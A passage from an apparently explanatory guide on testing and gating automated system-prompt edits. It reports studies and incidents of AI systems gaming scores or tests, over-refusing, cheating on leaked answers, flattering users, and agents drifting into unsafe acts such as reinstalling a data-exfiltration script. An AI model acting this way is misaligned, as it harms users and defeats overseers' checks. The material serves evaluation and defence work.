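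Another option is to draw new cases for every round of a search. Hu and Tang suspected that reused cases also make a lucky prompt hard to replace, since later prompts have to beat its inflated score. Redrawing the cases did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it, but that test used only three runs, so it is weak evidence about other settings.

### Choosing probes for behaviour the score ignores

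Tests of the intended gain don't cover off-target behaviour, so the owner also needs probes whose results never reach the optimizer. Good sources for these probes are the requirements in the old prompt, every deleted line, past complaints and unusual inputs from the system's logs. The table gives examples for the fictional company.

| Behaviour | Example probes | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Matched requests, such as explaining a hidden-fee clause and drafting one to deceive a supplier | The share refused in each group, and what the assistant does instead of refusing |
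| Honesty | Clauses that depend on a missing appendix, and users who insist that a correct answer is wrong | Whether the assistant admits that information is missing, and whether it abandons a correct answer |
| Tool use | Tasks that need a policy search, tasks that don't, and tasks where the search tool is unavailable | The number of calls, what they request, and repeated attempts |
| Length | Ordinary clauses and very long ones | The median length, the longest tenth of answers, and answers cut off before the end |
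| Tone | Polite, joking and hostile messages about the same clause | Ratings from people who don't know which prompt produced the reply |

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested how GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad affect unscored behaviour. They fixed their hypotheses and measures before the main runs. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt required a single JSON object with a short answer and the titles of the supporting paragraphs. It also told the model to answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain enough information. The optimizers received only the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. Han and Kim removed the supporting paragraphs from 150 of the 450 test questions, so the correct answer to those 150 was "UNANSWERABLE".

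The table shows percentages, averaged over three runs of each optimizer. Han and Kim limited outputs to 200 tokens during the optimization and the main test. They later tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024.

| Measure | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact matches | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
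| No readable JSON object | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No readable JSON object | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Declined when evidence was missing | 200 | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| Declined when evidence was missing | 1,024 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

With the lower limit, the optimized prompts appeared to make the model less honest because many responses reached 200 tokens before any answer appeared. Han and Kim examined the outputs and found that the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. The scoring rule counted a missing object as a violation of every requirement. Under MIPROv2's prompts, the model was scored as declining only 22.2% of the questions it couldn't answer from the text, and citation failures rose by 10.7 to 41.6 points depending on the optimizer. With the higher limit, the apparent dishonesty disappeared and accuracy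 rose further.

A reviewer would probably not have predicted this from the text, because the key phrase of the requirement was still in the optimized prompt in 61 of 63 checks. A length probe would have found the cause more directly than an honesty probe, since the 90th-percentile response length rose from 85 tokens to between 235 and 355 with the higher limit. An owner who sees several measures get worse together should therefore read some of the raw outputs before trying to fix each measure.

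Han and Kim also ran the starting prompt twice to measure how often results change without an edit. New violations appeared on at most 0.7% of cases, so chance can't explain the large changes. The study used one task model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and small optimization budgets. On another question-answering task, SQuAD 2.0, the optimized prompts made the model somewhat better at declining unanswerable questions.

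### Measuring refusals in both directions

Refusal probes need safe requests as well as unsafe ones. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model refuse everything looks like an improvement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory to separate two possible changes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

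d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily in general.

Suppose an edit raises refusals of unsafe requests from 80% to 92%, but also raises refusals of safe requests from 5% to 14%. Before the edit, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5 and c is about 0.4. Afterwards, d′ is still about 2.5, but c has fallen to about −0.2. The model refuses more requests of both kinds and is no better at telling them apart.

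Gupta and Tanwisuth found this pattern across 13 models and 24 kinds of system prompt, covering eight priorities at three levels of detail. Every model refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering. The choice of priority had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. More detailed instructions also made models more willing to refuse without reliably improving d′. An owner who edits a prompt to make an assistant safer should therefore expect it to refuse more harmless requests, and should measure how often it does.

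The evidence is weaker for the newest models because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open models. Their analysis treats a clarifying question or a safe alternative like full compliance, so they classified those responses separately. An owner should also classify them separately, since replacing refusals with useful alternatives may be an improvement.

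### Safety drift in agents that revise their own notes

Refusals can also change when nobody has edited an instruction about safety. The clearest evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), in which a coding agent solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the agent harmful programming requests. Before it had any saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests. With the strategies in its context and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

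Shao and colleagues also optimized the workflow of a programming system, meaning the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three solutions independently, then combined them in a step that favoured the most detailed one. For a harmful request, this was often the most dangerous solution. A reviewer could easily approve the workflow, because the harm came from applying an ordinary preference for detail to requests outside the test set.

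In another experiment, they gave seven models hand-written histories of past actions and customer ratings. The models tended to repeat whatever had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical assistant offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none without the histories. The histories were written for the test, so the percentage isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

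The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent over 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it began to associate refunds with good ratings after granting an unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating. The exact timing is uncertain because they used only ten test queries at each check. But a system that revises its own notes needs repeated tests, because passing at round 50 doesn't guarantee that it will pass at round 60.

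Longer prompts can also affect models, so the decline might have come from the amount of text instead of its content. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Agents saved experience only from harmless web and household tasks, but harmful requests then succeeded more often for all seven models. With GPT-4o on one web benchmark, the success rate rose from 37% to 51%, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase.

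Zhao and colleagues think such notes make agents more likely to act because they describe how to finish tasks but seldom when to stop. In a minority of the cases they examined, though, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce the right output format, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. A probe that records only whether the harm occurred can't distinguish greater willingness from greater ability. Adding records of refusals to the notes reduced the harm but led agents to refuse harmless requests, which is another reason to test both groups.

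A saved procedure can also carry harm from one task to another. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, someone else asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs the same script again.

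Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session that contained only harmless tasks. Half of the tasks before that session were malicious by design, and all the agents used the same underlying model, so these counts don't measure how often the problem would arise in normal work. Before the final tasks, the researchers deleted everything except the saved skills. They then checked separately whether a skill was unsafe, whether the agent retrieved it and whether it did harm. An owner can test any instruction file this way, by starting a new session that contains the file and none of the conversation that produced it.

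### Finding the responsible lines

Once a probe shows that behaviour has changed, the owner can look for the cause by deleting one line at a time from the new prompt, leaving the rest unchanged, and rerunning the same cases. This isolates each line, unlike the edits in the logs that Gong and Wen studied, which combined several changes.

Anthropic used such tests when it investigated complaints about Claude Code in April 2026. The word limits described earlier were one of three causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the product's default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it released a faulty change that made the program discard earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic said its usual evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first.

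Deletion tests and wider test coverage together showed that the word limits had hurt performance, which the tests before release had missed. Anthropic did not publish the number of test cases behind the 3% drop or the uncertainty of the figure, so outsiders can't judge how precise it is. The company has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

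Anthropic also says that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Deleting one line at a time can miss such combinations. Suppose the optimizer adds two lines to the fictional company's prompt:

- **Line A:** "Begin every explanation by naming the policy section from which the clause deviates."
- **Line B:** "End every explanation with the change the supplier must make."

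Either line could lead the assistant to look for a fault. The table shows invented rates at which it wrongly rejects sound clauses.

| | Line B present | Line B deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Line A present** | 24% | 23% |
| **Line A deleted** | 23% | 6% |

Deleting both lines lowers the rate by 18 points, but deleting either one alone lowers it by only 1 point, which could be chance. Either line is enough to cause the problem, so a reviewer who deletes only one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

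Two lines can also be harmless separately but harmful together, for example if they conflict. Deleting either one from the new prompt then fixes the problem, but adding either one alone to the old prompt doesn't reproduce it. The owner should therefore test both removing lines from the new prompt and adding them to the old one.

The number of runs grows quickly when an owner tests every pair of added lines. With ten added lines, the full prompt, the ten single deletions and the 45 double deletions make 56 versions, or 25,760 runs on 460 cases. The owner can avoid most of these runs by first deleting all ten lines to confirm that they are responsible, then testing only pairs that concern the same subject or output. Even if none of the 55 deletions had any effect, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three apparent discoveries by chance, so the owner needs to confirm a suspicious line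 on fresh cases.

Deleting a line removes its meaning, but it also shortens the prompt, brings other lines together and may leave a reference to something that no longer exists. Replacing the line with neutral text of similar length, much as Zhao and colleagues did with saved experience, helps separate these effects. Even then, the result applies only to that line in that prompt and model.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

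All the tests so far require someone to decide what to measure. To find other changes, an owner can run the old and new prompts on the same varied inputs, then give the paired outputs to a language model and ask it to describe any consistent differences. The model might report that the new answers recommend getting legal advice more often. This is only a hypothesis, since a model asked for differences may invent some. The owner should test it on new pairs, using either software or people who aren't told which prompt produced each answer. If the recommendation appears in 4% of the old answers and 31% of the new ones, the difference is probably real, and someone can decide whether it matters.

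In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) used comparison to detect harmful updates to an agent's saved programs or memories. Their method starts from the fact that two updates with the same score can behave differently. In one simulated world, an agent must reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two programs get there in the same number of steps and earn the same reward, but one knocks the sushi off, so no rule that uses only those two measures can tell the programs apart.

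Before accepting an update, DoppelVet searches for an alternative with exactly the same scores but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting state, and a language model then judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. Because language models can favour whichever item comes first, the model judges the pair in both orders and the method averages the results. If the search finds no suitable alternative, the method makes no decision and leaves the agent unchanged.

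Duan and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over nine judging models, the method raised AUC from 0.762 to 0.940 for programs in simple simulated worlds, and from 0.681 to 0.826 for memories written in ordinary language by customer-service agents. The second result is more relevant to prompts, and it means the method still misranks about 17% of such pairs.

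AUC can be roughly converted to a detection rate if the risk scores of harmful and harmless updates follow bell curves of equal width. If the owner accepts false alarms on 10% of harmless updates, an AUC of 0.940 corresponds to catching about 82% of the harmful ones, and an AUC of 0.826 to about 52%. At an AUC of 0.826, if 50 of 1,000 updates were harmful, the method would catch 26, miss 24 and raise 95 false alarms.

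The method also depends on which alternative the update is compared with. If both updates have the same fault, the comparison may not reveal it, and Duan and colleagues note that preferring one update doesn't certify either as safe. The old prompt is a natural alternative for a prompt edit, but comparing the two can't reveal a fault that the edit left in place.

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses its own inputs. It questions the system over many turns, follows up on odd answers and reports behaviour that might be a problem. It can reach situations that a fixed set of inputs doesn't contain, such as a user who becomes hostile after ten polite messages. But an empty report is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent misses a real change.

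The owner can estimate the agent's detection rate by planting known changes in copies of the prompt and counting how many the agent finds. If it finds 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Some copies should have no planted change, to measure false alarms. If the aim is to test what the agent can learn from behaviour, it shouldn't see the prompt's text, because it might read the planted line. The estimate is probably too high for an optimizer's edits, since people can plant only the kinds of change they have thought of.

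## Deciding whether to accept, deploy or withdraw an edit

Besides testing an edit, the owner has to decide which results block its deployment, who may overrule a block, and how to undo the change if it goes wrong. It is best to decide this before the scores arrive, because a large gain makes it tempting to excuse a failed check. PROCTOR, the system Wahi built for the optimization loops in his field report, shows how this can work.

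### Who may do what

PROCTOR divides the work between a coordinating agent, called the Orchestrator, and three language-model workers.

| Role | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests and mechanical checks, applies approved edits and keeps the records | Apply an edit that failed a check or that the Teacher rejected |
| Critic | Reads the current prompt and the failed training cases, then diagnoses the cause | Propose new wording |
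| Optimizer | Turns the diagnosis into a patch, a small set of changes to the prompt | Run tests or apply its own patch |
| Teacher | Reads the patch and approves or rejects it | Rewrite the patch or apply it |

Wahi separated the Critic from the Optimizer because a single model might invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it was already going to make. The three workers have no tools and can't see files. They start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones, so everything the system has learned is in the prompt or the Orchestrator's scorecard, where a person can read it. But all four roles use models from the same family, so they may share blind spots.

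### The order of the checks

A patch goes through three stages:

1. The Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. The patch may add no more than one worked example and change no more than two instructions, or five if the Critic has found that the prompt needs restructuring. It may not tell the assistant to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. The Orchestrator also applies the patch provisionally to confirm that software can still read the prompt and that the output format and task definition are unchanged.
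2. The Teacher grades the text of the patch.
3. The Orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. It keeps the patch if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

If a patch fails at any stage, the Optimizer receives the reason and may revise the patch up to three times. When the pass rate falls, the Critic first examines the newly failed cases. If the revisions also fail, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

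A mechanical rejection always overrides the Teacher's approval. Wahi gives the mechanical checks this authority because they aren't affected by how persuasive a patch is, whereas a language model may approve a harmful patch that reads well.

The rule at the third stage is lenient. It keeps a patch on a tie, so unnecessary text can slowly build up in the prompt. Each test runs only once, so a slightly harmful patch can also pass by luck. The rule also depends entirely on the evaluator. It would have kept both the stock preamble and the deletion of the tax rules, because both raised the score.

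### PROCTOR's record

Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty iterations.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the Orchestrator applied the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the assistant to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many worked examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |

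Not all 13 cases were harmful edits stopped in time. The two patches with too many examples apparently followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the mechanical check allowed only one. The impossible test case exposed leaked answers, not a bad patch. A person may have caught the placeholder.

The Teacher had approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including the one that cut a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests therefore caught more than any other check, although some of the smaller falls may have been due to chance. The log can't show how many harmful edits passed every stage, and Wahi did not run the same loops without the checks for comparison.

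The evidence that accepted edits work on new cases comes from one suite. PROCTOR sets aside some of the cases at the start, with the same share of passes and failures as the rest. The workers never see these held-out cases, and the Orchestrator reads only their overall pass rate. It records a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, so none of the seven compliance suites has one.

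On the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two more passes). Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, and this is the only result on which he would defend a claim that the improvement generalizes. However, if the edit fixed two held-out cases and broke none, an edit with no real effect would do as well a quarter of the time, the same chance as getting heads on two coin tosses. The result is encouraging but weak, and the same judge scored both groups. The published specification also limits held-out sets to eight cases, so this run did not follow it exactly.

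Wahi recorded that the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens in this run, while the test suite used about 45 million, 3,000 times as many. The mechanical checks use almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first and the test suite last. A second reviewing model would use few additional tokens, but running every test three times to reduce the noise would nearly triple the total.

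The field report doesn't show whether PROCTOR produces better prompts than other optimizers, which Wahi leaves to a companion paper.

### Faults in the design

The Teacher is a language model with the same weaknesses as any other judge. The Optimizer has access to the Teacher's objections while it revises a patch, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better suited to this Teacher. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason. An owner could go further and have a person read every patch that needed more than one attempt.

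The scan for tool instructions recognizes only the phrasings on its list. It would probably catch "open the results file" but could miss "base your answer on whatever the workspace already contains". Removing the assistant's tools, which PROCTOR also does, is a stronger safeguard because the assistant then can't follow the instruction however it is worded.

The conflict over worked examples arose because the limits were in two places, the workers' instructions and the code for the checks. Such conflicts waste attempts and are easy to avoid if the instructions and the checks take their limits from a single file.

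### Canary cases

Wahi now plants impossible test cases, called canary cases, in each suite, an idea he got from the accidental test case that exposed the leaked answers. The name comes from computer security, where a canary token is a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it reveals an intruder. An agent can't pass a canary case without cheating, so a score of 100% triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. This works even if the answers leaked by a route nobody has thought of.

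Raising the alarm whenever the canary passes is safer than waiting for a perfect score, because an agent that copied the canary's answer could still fail another case, for example through a formatting error.

A badly chosen canary produces false alarms. Suppose the fictional company takes a harmless clause and sets the expected verdict to "not acceptable". If the assistant wrongly rejects 6% of sound clauses, it has about a 6% chance of passing this canary by mistake. Over 50 candidate prompts with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%. A better canary would require the explanation to cite section 97 of a policy that has only 12 sections, which the assistant would almost never do by mistake. A lenient judge might pass an answer that doesn't cite it, but that alarm would be useful because it would reveal a fault in the judge.

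Canaries can also miss leaks that cover only some of the cases. If an agent can find the answers to a random 20% of the cases, a single canary has an 80% chance of missing the leak. With five canaries the chance is 33% (0.8⁵), and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%. Wahi notes that an agent could also cheat selectively and fail the canary on purpose, though he hasn't seen this happen. Canaries don't detect a judge's preference for certain words or wrong labels in other cases.

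Because honest agents always fail the canary, an optimizer may try to fix that failure. PROCTOR's Critic reads failed training cases, so a canary among them could lead to a rule that treats an ordinary full stop as a violation. The owner should exclude canaries from both the feedback and the pass rate.

### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that applies a similar search to software. Language models rewrite marked sections of a program, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores each version. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates:

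- **Validation** checks the program's syntax and security without running its main logic.
- **Verification** runs functional tests in an isolated environment.
- **Evaluation** measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed.

As in PROCTOR, the gate that uses the fewest resources runs first. A program that fails validation skips the other two gates and gets a score such as minus one trillion, so the search can't select it.

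Verification is more gradual because the penalty depends on the share of tests a program passes, so the search can repair a nearly correct program step by step. However, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the search may still break a constraint if doing so adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. For example, if a violation adds 0.22 and the penalty subtracts 0.10, the program still gains 0.12. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid whatever their score. Outright rejection, as in PROCTOR, avoids having to guess the right penalty but gives the search less guidance.

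Some of Google Cloud's other precautions would work equally well for prompts, such as keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see and confirming that nothing outside the marked sections has changed. Its check for forbidden functions is less reliable for prompts, because software can parse code exactly, but a request for a file can be worded in many ways in English. Google Cloud also recommends running each program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. This test doesn't suit language models, because they can give different answers to the same input without cheating.

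AlphaEvolve sends details of failures back to the language model, so the cases that produced them can't serve as independent evidence. When the program produces a model or data pipeline, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* therefore calls for a strict split between training and validation data and a further check of the winners on held-out data. PROCTOR checks its held-out score after every iteration. This gives an earlier warning of overfitting, but the held-out set loses its independence sooner.

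The last step in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* is to retrieve the best program, or a lower-ranked one with a better balance of results, and build it into the user's system. The guide doesn't include a step for releasing the program gradually or withdrawing it. It also doesn't provide measurements of how well its recommendations work.

### What developers disclose about prompt changes

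Developers have disclosed some of their procedures for changing system prompts, often after a failure. After withdrawing the word limits from Claude Code in April 2026, Anthropic widened its tests and built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. For any change that might make the model less capable, it will add a soak period of limited use and then release the change gradually. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code.

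Anthropic also plans to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. It wrote the word limits while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but they also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The announcement doesn't specify how large a performance drop would block a change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new controls would have prevented the 3% drop.

A review procedure helps only if nobody can bypass it. In May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot without authorization, and the bot told users that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised new controls and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that stores files and records changes to them.

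Two months later, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this line never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he advised it to publish each new prompt automatically when it is deployed. xAI still listed the repository as public in September 2026, but a public copy is a reliable record only if it always matches the prompt in use.

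Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed system prompts for their leading models. It also quotes the EU's code of practice for AI, which asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A single copy of a prompt doesn't show what changed or why. Anthropic's published prompts go back to July 2024, and Willison had Claude Code turn them into a version history to compare one model's prompt with the next. The history covers only the parts that Anthropic publishes.

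Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that by April 2026, the published code for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, contained what looked like the whole system prompt for GPT-5.5. The prompt banned mentions of goblins and several other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures during training, and GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added the ban to reduce these metaphors and published a command that lets users run Codex without the ban.

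An instruction like this compensates for a fault in a particular model's weights, so when the model changes, its owner should test whether the instruction is still needed. Otherwise it can stay in the prompt long after it stops being useful.

Developers also have to decide what to do when reviewers' judgments conflict with test results. Before the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's evaluations were positive, and so were its A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. OpenAI launched the update and later withdrew it. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time and has since added one. The update changed the model, but the same conflict can arise over a prompt. A prompt's owner could require a specific test for any serious doubt a reviewer raises before release,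 even if scores on other tests are good.

### Staged release and withdrawal

In a staged release, a small share of inputs goes to the new prompt while the rest stay with the old one. Running both at once makes problems easier to recognize. Anthropic, by contrast, at first had trouble distinguishing complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback.

A staged release can still miss a small decline. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a fall in sound answers from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 graded answers for each prompt. If the fictional company reviews 50,000 clauses a year and sends 10% of them to the new prompt, collecting 3,800 answers from that prompt would take about 39 weeks. A staged release is better at limiting the damage from severe failures and revealing unusual inputs that the tests left out.

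To make quick withdrawal possible, the owner should save the old prompt and the version of the model it ran on before the release, write down what would trigger a withdrawal, and name someone who can order it. The system should record which prompt produced each answer. Restoring the old prompt doesn't correct decisions people have already made using the new one. It also doesn't remove notes or skills that an agent saved in the meantime, which can carry the new prompt's behaviour into later sessions.

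### One edit from draft to withdrawal

Suppose the fictional company has dropped the sentence about policy sections and adopted these gates. It uses 80 of its 100 past clauses for training and holds out the other 20. The Critic finds that the assistant accepted payment terms of 45 business days, which is nine weeks, or 63 calendar days. The policy allows only 60 calendar days.

The Optimizer drafts this patch: "Convert business days to calendar days before comparing a deadline with the policy. Check the holiday calendar in the shared folder first." The table shows invented results for the patch at each gate.

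| Gate | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | The scan finds an instruction to open a file. | Return the patch to the Optimizer, which deletes the second sentence. The revised patch passes. |
| Reviewing model | The rule is short and applies beyond the failed cases. | Approve |
| Lawyers read the rule | The policy gives its payment limit in calendar days. | Approve |
| Training and held-out cases | Passes rise from 50 to 54 in training and from 12 to 13 on the held-out cases. The canary fails, as it should. | Continue testing |
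| Fresh cases | On 300 new clauses, lawyers who don't know which prompt wrote each answer find 15 answers fixed and 3 broken. | Approve |
| Probes for other behaviour | Refusals, honesty, tool use, length and tone show no clear change. | Release to 10% of clauses |
| Staged release | In the third week, a buyer reports a wrong rejection. | Withdraw |

The rejected clause gave a supplier 10 business days to answer complaints, which is what the policy allows. The assistant converted the clause's deadline to 14 calendar days, compared that with the policy's 10, and rejected the clause. The lawyers had thought only of payment terms when they approved the rule, and the fresh cases happened to include no clause of this kind.

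Although the edit produced 12 more sound answers in the test of 300 clauses, the company withdraws it because the rule makes the assistant reject terms that the written policy expressly allows, and a narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. The company restores the old prompt, uses its records to find the roughly 290 clauses that the new prompt handled, and rechecks every one that mentions business days.

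The Optimizer then proposes: "If the policy gives a limit in calendar days and the clause uses business days, convert the clause's deadline before comparing them." This is a new patch, so it starts again at the mechanical checks, and the complaint clause is now one of the cases it has to pass.
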